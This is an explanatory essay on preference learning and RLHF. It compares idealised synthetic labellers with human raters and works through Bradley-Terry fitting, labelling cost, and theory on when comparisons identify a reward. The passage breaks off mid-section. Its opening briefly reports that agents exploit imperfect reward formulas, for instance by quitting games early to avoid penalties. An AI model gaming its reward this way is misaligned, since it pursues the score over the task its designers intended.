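# Whether idealised labellers with full knowledge of the target can replace human teachers in preference learning

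## How machines learn from comparisons, and why researchers simulate the person

Preference learning methods train an AI system from judgements about which of two behaviours is better. They grew out of reinforcement learning, in which an agent (a program that acts in an environment, such as a video game or a simulated robot body) learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. A designer usually writes the reward function, the formula that turns each situation and action into a number, but for many tasks nobody knows how to write one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. A person can recognise success by watching the robot, but the reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings. If a formula only roughly fits the task, agents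 exploit the mismatch. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) mentions agents that quit a game early to escape negative rewards.

In principle, a person could reward each action directly, but reinforcement learning can take hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, which is too much for anyone to score. Christiano and colleagues therefore asked people for relatively few comparisons and used them to train a second network to supply the rewards. They chose comparisons over absolute scores because people gave comparisons more consistently. Researchers call this approach preference-based reinforcement learning or, somewhat more broadly, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a name that became widely known after ChatGPT's release.

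In much of the research on these methods, a program compares the behaviours in place of a person. It can read the correct reward function, so it picks the better behaviour every time. Readers take the results as a guide to what would happen with people. How reliable that guide is depends on how the training works and on which of the person's jobs the program takes over.

### The training loop

Authors divide the procedure into two, three or four parts, but the content is much the same. Take a simulated two-legged robot that should learn to walk. In five steps, the loop runs like this:

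1. The agent acts. Its policy, the network that chooses an action in each situation, starts out close to random, so the first recordings show mostly flailing. Some methods first train the agent to reach as many different positions as possible, which gives the early recordings more variety.
2. A selection rule takes segments, short stretches of behaviour, from the recordings and puts them in pairs. Christiano and colleagues used clips of one to two seconds. The rule can choose at random, but many methods train several copies of the reward model (step 4) and choose the pairs on which the copies disagree most, on the reasoning that an answer there carries more information.
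3. A labeller watches both segments and picks the one that comes closer to the wanted behaviour. The labeller may also declare a tie or decline to answer, and a declined pair drops out of the data.
4. A fitting procedure adjusts the reward model, a network that gives each moment of behaviour a score, so that its scores agree as well as possible with all the labels collected so far.
5. The agent trains on those scores as though they were ordinary rewards. Its behaviour changes, and the loop starts again.

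The labeller has to keep answering throughout training because, as the agent improves, it produces behaviour that the earlier labels don't cover. For example, a reward model trained only on flailing has no basis for telling a good stride from a bad one.

None of these five steps uses the target reward, the function that scores behaviour correctly for the task. The agent can learn about the goal only through the labels of step 3. In the standard versions of several robot tasks, an episode ends when the robot falls over, which gives the agent a hint about the task. Christiano and colleagues removed such endings so that the agent had to rely on the labels.

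Language-model developers apply the same scheme to a model's answers. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the labeller compares two answers to the same prompt, the reward model gives each whole answer a single score, and the language model is then trained to produce answers that score well.

### From a label to a reward model

Step 4 needs a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write R(A) for the sum of the reward model's scores over segment A, and R(B) for the same sum over segment B. The model then gives the probability that the labeller prefers A:

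P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[R(A) − R(B)]))

Equal sums give a probability of one half, and it approaches 1 as A's sum increases relative to B's. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win.

If the reward model's scores add up to 3 over segment A and 2 over segment B, the difference is 1, and the predicted probability that a labeller chooses A is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73. Sums of 103 and 102 would give the same probability because only the difference matters, so the zero point of the scale cannot be determined from the labels.

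The fitting procedure measures how badly such a prediction misses the actual label with the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y · ln P(A over B) + (1 − y) · ln P(B over A)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and y is 1 if the labeller chose A, 0 if the labeller chose B and one half for a tie. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the label favours A, as the model does, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if the label favours B. The procedure computes the loss for every labelled pair and adjusts the network's parameters to lower the average.

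When A has the higher sum, a label for A widens the gap between the two sums, while a label for B narrows it and, if repeated enough, reverses their order. At a difference of 1, the slope of the loss is 0.27 for a label for A and 0.73 for a label for B, so the label for B moves the sums about 2.7 times as much. This imbalance grows as the difference increases. With sums of 7 and 2, the model gives A a probability above 99 per cent, so a label for A adds almost nothing to the loss and a label for B adds about 5.

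The formula therefore makes assumptions about the labeller as well as the behaviour. It assumes that people err often when two segments are close in value and almost never when one is far better. Christiano and colleagues doubted that errors become so rare, since a person can press the wrong button even on an easy pair. They modified the formula to treat one answer in ten as a random choice between the two segments. The predicted probability can then never exceed 0.95, which limits the loss from any single flipped label to about 3.

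### Why a program often answers in the person's place

Training uses a label in the same way whoever produced it, so a program can easily replace the person. The standard test tasks of reinforcement learning come with a reward function, which a researcher can hide from the agent and use in a labelling program instead. When a comparison is needed, the program adds up this target reward over each segment to get the segment return, then picks the segment with the higher return. Papers call such a program an oracle, a synthetic labeller or a scripted teacher. "Idealised labeller" is more descriptive, since the program combines several separate assumptions about what a labeller knows and does.

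Synthetic labels from the true reward function are the standard approach in reward modelling, according to *Non-Markovian Reward Modelling from Trajectory Labels via Interpretable Multiple Instance Learning* (2022). *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) reports the same practice in most preference-learning research in robotics and gives cost as the reason.

An idealised labeller answers at once and costs almost nothing, which matters because research takes many runs. A single run with a person is quite feasible. Christiano and colleagues hired contractors who took three to five seconds over an average comparison, and an experiment needed between half an hour and five hours of their time. But Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) compared two algorithms in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning. They ran each algorithm ten times on each of four tasks, which makes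 80 runs for one kind of labeller. If every run used 1,000 labels, people working at the contractors' pace would need between 67 and 111 hours to label them all. They would have to start again after each change to the code, because a changed algorithm makes the agent behave differently and so produces different pairs, which leaves the old labels of limited use.

Simulated labellers also make experiments easier to repeat. The same reinforcement learning algorithm can do well or badly depending on its random starting point, so researchers average over many runs. Human labellers add a second source of variation, and budgets rarely allow for enough people to average it out. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) warns that evaluations with only a few people can mislead through chance alone. *Persistent Rule-based Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2021)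 justifies using a simulated labeller on the grounds that it permits quick, repeatable tests under controlled settings. Researchers can also program it to deliver labels on whatever schedule the experiment requires, whereas people label in bursts and take breaks. Kaufmann and colleagues add that working with people requires building an interface they can use and coping with the delay between question and answer.

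The researcher also needs to grade the finished agent. When the target reward is known, they can simply let the agent act and add up the reward. Lee and colleagues divide that score by the score of an agent trained directly on the target reward, and call the result the normalised return. An agent that collects 800 points where the directly trained one collects 1,000 has a normalised return of 0.8. This ease of grading is a reason to choose tasks with a known reward, even with human raters. But once the reward function is there for grading, using it to produce the labels takes only a few more lines of code.

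Preference learning exists for tasks in which nobody can write down the reward, but an idealised labeller works only where somebody has. The field has known about this problem from the start. Christiano and colleagues noted that the situation without a reward function is where their method would be useful in practice, and that they could judge the agent's behaviour there only by eye. In *SPEAR*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) objected more sharply that a labeller with privileged access to the true reward is unrealistic and contradicts the purpose of preference learning. That objection matters a great deal if the aim is to train a household robot, but little if it is to find a bug in the code.

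### Three senses of "replace"

Much of the disagreement about idealised labellers comes from running together three different jobs that one might give them.

The most modest use of a simulated labeller is to test an algorithm. A researcher may want to know whether the algorithm runs properly, or whether some part of it, such as the rule that selects pairs, contributes anything. To test a part, the researcher keeps the labeller fixed, changes or removes the part, and compares the returns. If the agent fails to learn even from faultless labels, the researcher can rule out labelling mistakes and look for the problem in the algorithm and the code. These tests don't assume that people answer as the program does. Their main limit is that they cannot show whether a component designed to cope with labelling mistakes works, because the labeller makes none.

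Using the program as a predictor requires a stronger claim, that an algorithm that does well with the idealised labeller will also do well when human raters supply the labels. Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?*, treat this as something to establish by experiment, since success in simulation is of practical interest only if it carries over. The prediction can concern the order of two algorithms or the level that each one reaches, and it can be right about the order but wrong about the level. Suppose two algorithms reach normalised returns of 0.9 and 0.8 with the program, and 0.6 and 0.5 with people. The simulated results rank the algorithms correctly but badly overstate how well both work, so they are good enough for choosing between the algorithms but not for deciding whether to deploy one.

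Researchers who simulate the users of AI assistants face a similar problem. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) score a simulator separately on whether it ranks the assistants correctly and on whether it behaves like real users, both in aggregate and case by case. Likewise, a simulated labeller might rank algorithms correctly while giving answers that no person would give, and researchers would then want to know why the ranking was right before relying on it for a new task.

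The most ambitious use of a simulated labeller is to supply the training signal in a real task, with no person comparing anything. A strictly idealised labeller can't do this, because there is no target reward for it to read. Its replacement has to form its own judgement, and is usually another AI model. Wu and colleagues give a written description of a task to a vision-language model, which takes in both images and text, and have it compare recordings of robots, including a physical one. Developers of language models do the equivalent with text and call it AI feedback. Part of the appeal is again that AI labels are cheaper. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert puts a human preference label at about a dollar or more and one from an AI model at less than a cent.

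Such a judge is not guaranteed to be right. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while labels from AI models have little noise but a lot of bias. Noise tends to average out as labels accumulate, but bias does not. A judge that always favours the longer answer will keep doing so however many pairs it labels, and the reward model will learn to do the same. In a benchmark, the researcher can detect this bias by checking the agent against the target reward. A real task has no target reward to check against, so somebody has to look at what the agent does.

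## What the idealised labeller is assumed to know and do

To grade an agent trained on somebody's preferences, Christiano and colleagues first had to define how preferences relate to a reward function. Let r be a function that gives a number for each observation and action. Preferences are "generated by" r if the labeller prefers segment A to segment B whenever

r summed over A > r summed over B

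If a person's preferences meet this condition, an agent that does what the person wants should also collect a high total of r, so a researcher who knows r can use r to grade the agent. A person's judgements may not meet the condition, but an idealised labeller's do by construction, with the target reward as r. For example, if the rewards at three successive moments are 1, 1 and 1 in segment A and 0, 0 and 4 in segment B, the labeller picks B because its total is 4 and A's is 3.

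The definition does not cover equal sums. In that case, the program that Christiano and colleagues used reports a tie, while Lee and colleagues' formula for a perfect labeller makes the second segment the winner.

The rule is short, but it assumes a lot about what the labeller can see, how it judges and how long it can keep labelling.

### Reading the reward instead of watching a video

A human rater has to judge from a video how well the agent is doing, while the program reads the reward directly, including any part that isn't visible on screen. For example, the robot tasks in OpenAI Gym, a widely used collection of test environments, subtract a penalty for large torques, the turning forces that the motors apply at the joints. Suppose two simulated robots each earn 5 points for walking, but one loses 0.3 points to the torque penalty and the other loses 0.4. A program with the full formula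 always ranks the first robot higher, while a person sees two equally good walks.

Christiano and colleagues concluded that reward functions with such a term represent human preferences poorly, so they removed the torque penalties. They had also removed the episode endings, which meant that falling over no longer stopped a robot from earning more reward. They replaced the endings with a penalty, both in the robot tasks and in the program's feedback on every Atari game except Pong, and the agent had to learn this penalty from the labels. The target reward in these experiments is therefore an edited version of the benchmark's own, with some of the edits made to remove what a viewer cannot see.

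Even with one hidden term removed, the program has information that a person lacks. In a task where the agent balances a pendulum, the researchers warned their contractors that the pendulum would be off the side of the screen in many clips. A program that reads the simulator's state can still get the pendulum's position in those clips. For the Atari games, the researchers asked contractors to play for five minutes before labelling, because short clips often don't show what a game is about. The program can label clips without this preparation.

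### Adding up the segment and comparing without error

The idealised labeller gives every moment of a clip equal weight. Christiano and colleagues noted that their formula for predicting choices likewise treats people as indifferent to when things happen within a clip. Lee and colleagues thought people might instead remember the end of a clip best.

Some of the instructions to the contractors do not match a plain sum of rewards either. One task requires a robot arm to keep its tip close to a target. Under the contractors' guide, staying at an intermediate distance throughout was better than being near for part of the clip and far for the rest. For example, one arm might spend half the clip 1 centimetre from the target and half 9 centimetres away, while another stays 5 centimetres away. If the reward falls in proportion to distance, the two sums are equal and the program records a tie, but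 a contractor who follows the guide picks the second arm.

For a one-legged hopping robot, the guide put movement to the right first and used the height of the robot's centre only if two clips were "roughly tied" on movement. This rule is sensible for a person, but it can produce preferences that no reward function generates. Suppose the robot moves 10, 9 and 8 centimetres to the right in clips A, B and C, its centre is lowest in A and highest in C, and a rater treats a difference of 1 centimetre, but not 2, as a rough tie. The rater prefers B to A and C to B because of height, but A to C because of distance. To match these preferences, a reward function would have to give B a higher total reward than A, C a higher total than B, and A a higher total than C, which is impossible.

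The idealised labeller has no rough ties. It separates returns of 100 and 100.001 as reliably as returns of 100 and 0. Lee and colleagues describe this ability with a rationality constant, written β, which controls how sharply a labeller's choices follow differences in return. It enters the Bradley-Terry formula as a multiplier, with R now standing for the return under the target reward:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β[R(A) − R(B)]))

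At β = 0 the labeller chooses at random. If the returns of two segments differ by 0.01, it chooses the better one about 50.2 per cent of the time at β = 1, 73 per cent at β = 100 and more than 99.99 per cent at β = 1,000. The idealised labeller is the limit as β goes to infinity, which always chooses the better segment, however small the difference.

People fall short of that limit in more than one way. A slip of the finger is as likely on an easy pair as on a hard one, so no finite β describes it. People may also confuse segments that look alike even if their returns differ. For example, a robot that just misses a button may move almost exactly like one that presses it. *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls access to an oracle a limiting assumption and proposes simulated labellers that err more often the more similar the two segments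 are.

Wu and colleagues point out that the usual rules for choosing which pairs to label assume an oracle that always gives a usable answer. Their vision-language model often declined to choose between recordings that looked nearly the same, so their method multiplies the information expected from an answer by the predicted chance of getting one. A pair with 0.8 units of expected information and a 20 per cent chance of an answer scores 0.16, while a pair with 0.4 units and a 90 per cent chance scores 0.36. Their method would choose the second pair, but a rule developed with the idealised labeller would choose the first.

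### Answering every query by one standard

The idealised labeller never declines a question, and if it reports ties at all, it does so only when the two reward sums are exactly equal. Such ties can arise often in games where points are rare. Christiano and colleagues found it fairly common for both Atari clips to score zero, although these ties never made up a large majority of their data. Their contractors applied a looser standard, answering "tie" if the clips looked about the same and "can't tell" if they could not follow what was happening.

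Task designers can keep exact ties rare by using dense rewards, which change at nearly every step. Lee and colleagues restricted their benchmark to such tasks, mainly because sparse rewards raise separate exploration problems. Recordings of real robots often have only one label, success or failure, for the whole attempt. Zhou and Biyik (2026) used such data in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, so they had to compare complete recordings instead of short segments.

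Researchers have adapted the instructions given to people, as well as the tasks. In *Leveraging Sub-optimal Data for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Muslimani and Taylor (2024) asked participants to compare clips of an agent learning to swing up a pole. Participants could call two clips equal, but they were told to prefer the one in which the pole was higher, even if the agent did badly in both. This makes the human rater more like the program, which also ranks two failures by small differences between them.

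The program also only responds to queries. In the usual arrangement described by *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026), the human answers the learner's queries and does not steer the curriculum. A human teacher who notices an error in the agent's understanding might prefer to pick an example that corrects it.

The reward function stays fixed, so the same pair gets the same label throughout, but a person may still be learning the task while labelling. All the idealised labels also come from one function, whereas a project that needs thousands of labels usually employs several people. Christiano and colleagues suggested that inconsistency between contractors who labelled the same run might be one reason human labels sometimes worked less well than synthetic ones. Zhou and Biyik designed their method to learn the preferences of one annotator. When they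 tried it and four alternatives on labels from a crowd, none of the five predicted the labels well, which they attributed to differences in the annotators' preferences.

Finally, the program does not tire and can follow any schedule. Christiano and colleagues wanted frequent labels early in training and fewer later, roughly halving the rate each time the agent's experience doubled. With contractors they could only approximate this schedule, and they attributed irregular progress on the hopping robot to one contractor who did not follow it. Labels that arrive in bursts can cover a narrow range of behaviour, since the agent changes little during a burst.

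Fatigue also limits how many labels a person can give. For their human study, Muslimani and Taylor chose two tasks that an agent could learn from 40 and 48 comparisons, and each participant's session still took 60 to 90 minutes. In *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL*, Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues (2026) tried budgets of 1,000 to 30,000 labels to find the smallest that let an existing algorithm succeed at least half the time. At the three to five seconds per comparison that Christiano and colleagues reported, 30,000 labels would take a person 25 to 42 hours without a break, for a single run. Ghosh and colleagues use "oracle" for a human or a vision-language model, although neither has the properties the word suggests.

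### The circularity argument

Wu and colleagues object that privileged access to the reward defeats the purpose of preference learning. Their objection can be made more precise. The idealised labeller is unavailable if nobody can write the reward down, and if somebody has, a developer could train the agent on it directly, without labels.

Christiano and colleagues ran experiments both with and without a known reward. On the standard tasks, which already had one, they could run an idealised labeller alongside the human contractors. They also taught the hopping robot to do backflips, a behaviour for which they did not see how to write a reward. They answered 900 comparisons themselves in less than an hour and judged the result from the videos. To use an idealised labeller on this task, they would first have had to write the backflip reward, and they would then not have needed the comparisons.

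The usual reply is that a benchmark needs a known answer. Lee and colleagues agree that real human feedback would be the ideal test, but nobody can access the reward function in a person's head, so nobody can measure exactly how well an agent has satisfied it. This reply succeeds for testing an algorithm. The researcher already knows the reward and wants to find out whether the algorithm can recover it from comparisons, so it doesn't matter that the agent could have been trained another way.

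Grading an agent requires a known reward, but people can still do the labelling. Christiano and colleagues had people supply the labels and then graded the agents on the target reward, as did Muslimani and Taylor. The case for having a program supply the labels too therefore rests on speed, cost and control, not on the need for a known reward in grading.

Predicting how an algorithm will perform with people also requires assuming that tasks with a known reward resemble tasks without one. There is some reason to doubt this, because the rewards people have managed to write down are likely to be the simple ones. Christiano and colleagues observed that all the reward functions in their robot tasks were second-degree polynomials of the inputs, and that a simpler method of learning the reward would have been enough if those were the only tasks. A reward that distinguishes a good backflip from a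 clumsy one, or a clean table from a messy one, may be much harder to learn, even from perfect labels.

The reply doesn't help when the labels are themselves the training signal, because the developer then wants to train an agent, not grade one. The circularity argument does need two qualifications. First, with 1,400 synthetic labels, Christiano and colleagues' robots did slightly better than robots trained directly on the true reward, perhaps because the learned reward also gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to reward. Comparisons can therefore be useful even when the reward is known, but they then reshape that reward rather than discover an unknown one. Second, in tasks such as mathematics problems, a program can check an answer without being told how to find it. Outside such cases, the circularity argument holds.

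### The practice from 2012 to 2026

The simulated labeller is older than deep preference learning. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, tested their method on four standard control problems, among them riding a simulated bicycle, with what they called an automated expert. This expert did not add up rewards. It knew a target policy that the researchers had designed by hand to perform nearly optimally, and it answered in three steps:

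1. It measured how far each of the two segments lay, on average, from what the target policy would have done from the same starting point.
2. It subtracted the distance of the first segment from that of the second, so that a positive result favoured the first.
3. It compared the result with a random number drawn from a normal distribution, and chose the first segment if the result was larger.

With the researchers' standard deviation of 1, a difference of 0.1 gave the closer segment a 54 per cent chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gave it 84 per cent, and a difference of 3 gave it 99.9 per cent. This labeller makes mistakes, so it is not idealised in the strict sense, but its mistakes follow exactly the formula that the learning algorithm uses to interpret the answers. The experiments therefore show how well the method works if its assumptions about the expert are true. The researchers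 had people in mind when they made one of their selection rules favour clearly different segments, noting that an expert finds similar ones hard to judge. But no person took part, and Christiano and colleagues later remarked that it was unclear whether the method could work with real human feedback.

Christiano and colleagues used contractors for the main comparison and the error-free program for much of the rest. When they removed parts of their algorithm one at a time to see what each contributed, they used only synthetic labels. In 2021 Lee and colleagues cited the Christiano paper and two of its successors as examples of evaluation with a perfect teacher. They called it unrealistic to rely on that teacher alone and built simulated labellers with faults.

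Muslimani and Taylor surveyed 45 preference-learning studies published between 2012 and 2024 to estimate how widespread the practice is. They found that only 22 had tested their algorithms with people other than the authors, and of those, 41 per cent included non-experts. One 2023 paper appears in their list both as a study with human participants and as one without, so the correct count is either 21 or 22 out of 44. They left out work on language models, purely theoretical papers and papers available only as preprints.

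A study with human participants may still rely mostly on simulation. Muslimani and Taylor argue that tests with real human feedback are essential, and they recruited 16 people for two tasks. But their simulated experiments with preferences covered four algorithms on nine tasks, with five runs of each. The imbalance is understandable given how long each session with a participant took.

The practice continues in 2026 alongside the criticism. In their main experiments, Zhou and Biyik compute the returns of two segments from the benchmark's reward and sample the label using Bradley-Terry probabilities. They fit their reward models with the same formula and score them by how well they predict held-out comparisons. As with the automated expert of 2012, the labeller's errors follow the same model that the learning method assumes. Such an experiment can show that one method needs fewer labels than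 another when the labeller follows the Bradley-Terry model, but it cannot test whether people follow it.

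## Theory: what error-free comparisons can and cannot reveal

An idealised labeller never gives a wrong answer, but its labels are not always more informative than those of a fallible human. In some tasks, a learner cannot work out which behaviour is best even from unlimited error-free labels, but it can if the labeller makes a certain kind of mistake.

### What it means for labels to identify a reward

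A reward is identifiable if unlimited labels would be enough to recover its optimal behaviour. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) defines this with a thought experiment. A labeller compares every possible pair of segments of some fixed length, infinitely often, and a learner collects all the reward functions that fit the labels as well as any function can. The target reward is identifiable if all of these functions have the same optimal policies as it does. Otherwise, the learner may settle on one with different optimal policies, and no further labels would correct it.

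A learner can find the best behaviour without recovering the exact target reward. Doubling every reward, for instance, never changes which behaviour is best. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) ask which reward functions would produce the same data, and whether the differences between them matter for the intended use. The differences are harmless if all of these reward functions lead to the same policy.

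Because the definition assumes unlimited data, negative results are stronger than positive ones. If unlimited labels cannot settle a question, a thousand cannot either, but a question that unlimited labels would settle may still need more than a thousand.

### A gamble that error-free labels cannot settle

In Theorem 3.2, Knox and colleagues state that error-free labels based on segment return do not always identify the reward. One task in which the labels fail is enough to prove this.

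In their example, the agent chooses once between a safe action and a risky one, and all later rewards are 0. The safe action always gives a reward of 0. The risky action gives r half the time and −10 the other half, so its average reward is r/2 − 5, and it is the better choice if r is above 10. Its average reward is +0.5 at r = 11 and −0.5 at r = 9.

A recording can show only the safe payment, a win or a loss. An error-free labeller prefers the win to the safe payment, the safe payment to the loss, and the win to the loss. It gives these three answers for any positive r, including 9 and 11. A reward function with a prize of 9 therefore fits the labels as well as one with a prize of 11, but the first makes the agent play safe and the second makes it gamble. Further labels only repeat these three answers, which proves the theorem.

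The labels rank the outcomes but don't show how far apart they are in value. Economists call this kind of scale ordinal, while a cardinal scale also fixes the relative distances between outcomes. An ordinal scale is enough for choosing between guaranteed outcomes, but choosing between gambles requires a cardinal one, because the agent has to weigh the size of a possible gain against the size of a possible loss.

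Knox and colleagues also prove that the problem can arise when nothing is random. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either fail at once and lose 10 points or take a two-step detour that loses the same number of points at each step. A labeller who compares single steps will prefer a detour step to the failing step whenever the detour step loses fewer than 10 points. The labels are therefore the same whether each detour step loses 4 points or 6, but the whole detour loses 8 points in the first case and 12 in the second, so it is better than failing only in the first. Comparing two-step segments would settle this task, but for any fixed segment length one can build a task with a longer detour.

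The theorem proves that such tasks exist but doesn't show how common they are. If the agent played the gamble repeatedly and each segment covered two rounds, the labeller would sometimes compare a win and a loss with two safe rounds. The win and the loss add up to +1 at r = 11 and −1 at r = 9, so the label would then depend on the prize. In benchmarks with dense rewards, each segment adds up many different rewards in varying proportions, and error-free comparisons of these sums can narrow down the rewards' relative magnitudes quite well. The failure is more of a concern when outcomes depend on chance and each segment contains only one outcome.

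Skalse and colleagues reach a similar conclusion even when the labeller may compare segments of any length. In some tasks, error-free comparisons determine everything about the reward except its overall scale, and not knowing the scale is harmless. In others, the comparisons cannot rule out any distortion that keeps zero at zero and preserves the order of the single-step rewards, such as changing a prize of 11 into one of 9. Skalse and colleagues point out error-free comparisons as an exception, since most of the data sources they examined are good enough for computing an optimal policy in the environment where the data came from.

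### How mistakes reveal magnitude

If the labeller now makes mistakes according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with a finite rationality constant β, the log-odds of choosing A over B are β times A's return minus B's. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probability of choosing A and the probability of choosing B. They are βr for choosing the win over the safe payment and 10β for choosing the safe payment over the loss.

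With β = 0.1, the labeller prefers the win to the safe payment 75.0 per cent of the time if the prize is 11 and 71.1 per cent of the time if it is 9. The smaller prize produces more mistakes, so a learner can estimate the prize from their frequency. It doesn't even need to know β, which cancels when it divides one log-odds by the other:

βr / 10β = r / 10

The agent should gamble whenever the ratio is above 1, and the ratio is 1.1 for a prize of 11 and 0.9 for a prize of 9.

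How useful the mistakes are depends on how often they occur. The last column of the table gives the approximate number of labels comparing the win with the safe payment needed to distinguish a prize of 11 or 9 from the break-even prize of 10. These numbers assume that the learner knows β and that the difference must be two standard errors, a common statistical threshold.

| β | Prefers win to safe, r = 11 | Prefers win to safe, r = 9 | Labels needed |
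|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 52.7% | 52.2% | 160,000 |
| 0.1 | 75.0% | 71.1% | 2,000 |
| 1 | 99.998% | 99.988% | 80,000 |
| infinite (idealised labeller) | 100% | 100% | no number is enough |

At β = 1, the labeller makes a mistake about once in 60,000 comparisons if the prize is 11 and once in 8,100 if it is 9. Labels could in principle distinguish the two prizes, but no ordinary experiment would collect enough of them. At β = 0.01, the choices are so close to random that the difference is again hard to detect. Even the 2,000 labels needed at β = 0.1 exceed the 1,400 that Christiano and colleagues used to train a robot, although a reward model can pool evidence from many pairs that involve the same rewards.

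Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If a labeller with Bradley-Terry noise compares segments of every length, unlimited labels determine the reward of every possible step exactly. Noisy comparisons therefore leave less ambiguity about the reward than error-free ones. Skalse and colleagues caution that the result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise. It also depends on unlimited data, which let the learner measure the exact choice probability for every pair.

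The same effect appears when a learner watches what someone does instead of asking for comparisons. Suppose one of two actions is better by an unknown amount. A perfectly rational person always takes the better action, which reveals nothing about the amount, while a noisy person takes it more often when the amount is larger. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) prove in *Human irrationality* that in tasks with two actions and a single state, noisy choices can reveal everything about the reward while perfect choices reveal nothing.

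They also simulated eight kinds of irrationality in 20 small random tasks, each with 64 candidate rewards. For every kind except a distorted perception of gains and losses, at least one setting let a learner infer the reward better than it could from perfectly rational behaviour, provided the learner knew exactly how the simulated person was irrational.

Systematic error also helped. Chan and colleagues simulated a car merging into traffic and had a learner infer which of four possible rewards the driver had. A driver that planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so watching it removed less than 1 per cent of the learner's initial uncertainty. A driver that planned only three steps ahead went off the road to overtake if its reward gave enough weight to speed, and merged normally otherwise. Watching this driver removed about half of the uncertainty.

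### Comparing decisions instead of outcomes

A learner can also infer magnitudes from an error-free labeller if the labeller compares decisions instead of outcomes. In the gamble example, suppose the labeller compares the risky action with the safe one before anyone knows the result. An error-free labeller prefers the risky action at r = 11 and the safe action at r = 9, so a single label distinguishes the two values.

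Varying the odds of the gamble would reveal the size of the prize, r. The labeller switches to the gamble when the chance of winning reaches 10 / (10 + r), which is 47.6 per cent for a prize of 11 and 52.6 per cent for a prize of 9. Skalse and colleagues prove that error-free preferences between such gambles determine the reward closely enough to identify the optimal policy in the given environment.

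*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (Laidlaw and Russell, 2021) studies the same idea in yes-or-no decisions. In one example, an emergency-room doctor decides whether to treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating someone who doesn't need it and 1 − c the loss from failing to treat someone who does. An optimal doctor treats every patient whose probability of a heart attack is at least c, so the threshold reveals how the doctor weighs the two mistakes.

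If every diagnosis were certain, all such doctors would make the same decisions whatever their c. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no algorithm could then recover c reliably, however many decisions it observed. With uncertain diagnoses, the number of decisions that suffices is

ln(2/δ) / (pε)

where ε is the desired precision, δ is the accepted chance of missing it, and p measures how densely the patients' probabilities lie around the threshold. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, p is 1, and 74 decisions are enough to find c to within 0.05 with 95 per cent confidence. If a tenth as many patients fall near the threshold, it takes 738.

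The doctor in this model makes the best possible decision on the available evidence. The uncertainty comes from the situation, so the result does not support adding random errors to labels, but it does suggest choosing questions with no obvious answer. In preference learning, however, the labeller usually sees a recording of what happened, and if the agent won, the recording does not show that it might have lost.

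Knox and colleagues keep the recordings but change the standard by which the labeller judges them. Their labeller prefers the segment with the lower regret, which measures how far the agent's actions fell short of the best available ones:

regret of a segment = sum over its steps of [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a)]

Here V\*(s) is the return an agent can expect from situation s if it acts optimally from then on. Q\*(s, a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a first and acts optimally afterwards. The difference V\*(s) − Q\*(s, a) is zero for an optimal action and positive for any other.

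In the gamble, taking the risk is the best action at r = 11, so V\* is 0.5, and the regret is 0 for the risky action and 0.5 for the safe one. At r = 9, the safe action is best, so V\* is 0, and the regret is 0 for the safe action and 0.5 for the risky one. An error-free labeller that judges by regret therefore prefers both the win and the loss to the safe payment at r = 11, and prefers the safe payment to both at r = 9. It treats the win and the loss as equal because the agent made the same decision in each.

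Theorem 3.1 of Knox and colleagues states that labels based on regret always identify the reward. The proof takes three steps:

1. Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when every action in a segment is optimal.
2. Unlimited labels rank all the segments by regret, so the segments at the top of the ranking are the optimal ones.
3. Those segments contain every optimal action in every situation. Any learned reward that reproduces the ranking therefore has the same optimal policies as the target reward.

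The theorem only requires the labeller to prefer the segment with lower regret more than half the time and to show no preference between segments with equal regret, so it covers error-free labels as well as noisy ones.

However, a labeller that computes regret has to know much more. It needs V\* and Q\*, which amounts to having solved the task already. A researcher can calculate these values exactly in a small grid world, but in a robot simulation would probably have to estimate them by first training an agent on the target reward. Wilson and colleagues' automated expert relied on similar knowledge.

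Knox and colleagues acknowledge that a regret-based model assumes human raters can recognise optimal behaviour, which is less plausible if they lack expertise. The model also assumes that raters ignore luck, so they would prefer a gamble that lost 10 points over a safe option that scored 0 if the gamble had the higher expected return. Experiments are needed to determine whether people judge by regret or by return.

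### A shift that noise does not reveal

Some ambiguities remain even when the labeller makes mistakes. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for every step until it reaches a goal three steps away. The shortest route scores −3, and longer routes score less. Adding 2 points to every step raises the shortest route's score to +3, but an agent that wanders forever keeps earning points, so the best behaviour is now to avoid the goal.

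Labels based on return cannot distinguish the two rewards if both segments in every pair have the same length. For segments of five steps, the shift adds 10 to each return and leaves the difference unchanged, so a labeller with Bradley-Terry noise makes each choice, including the mistaken ones, with the same probability under both rewards.

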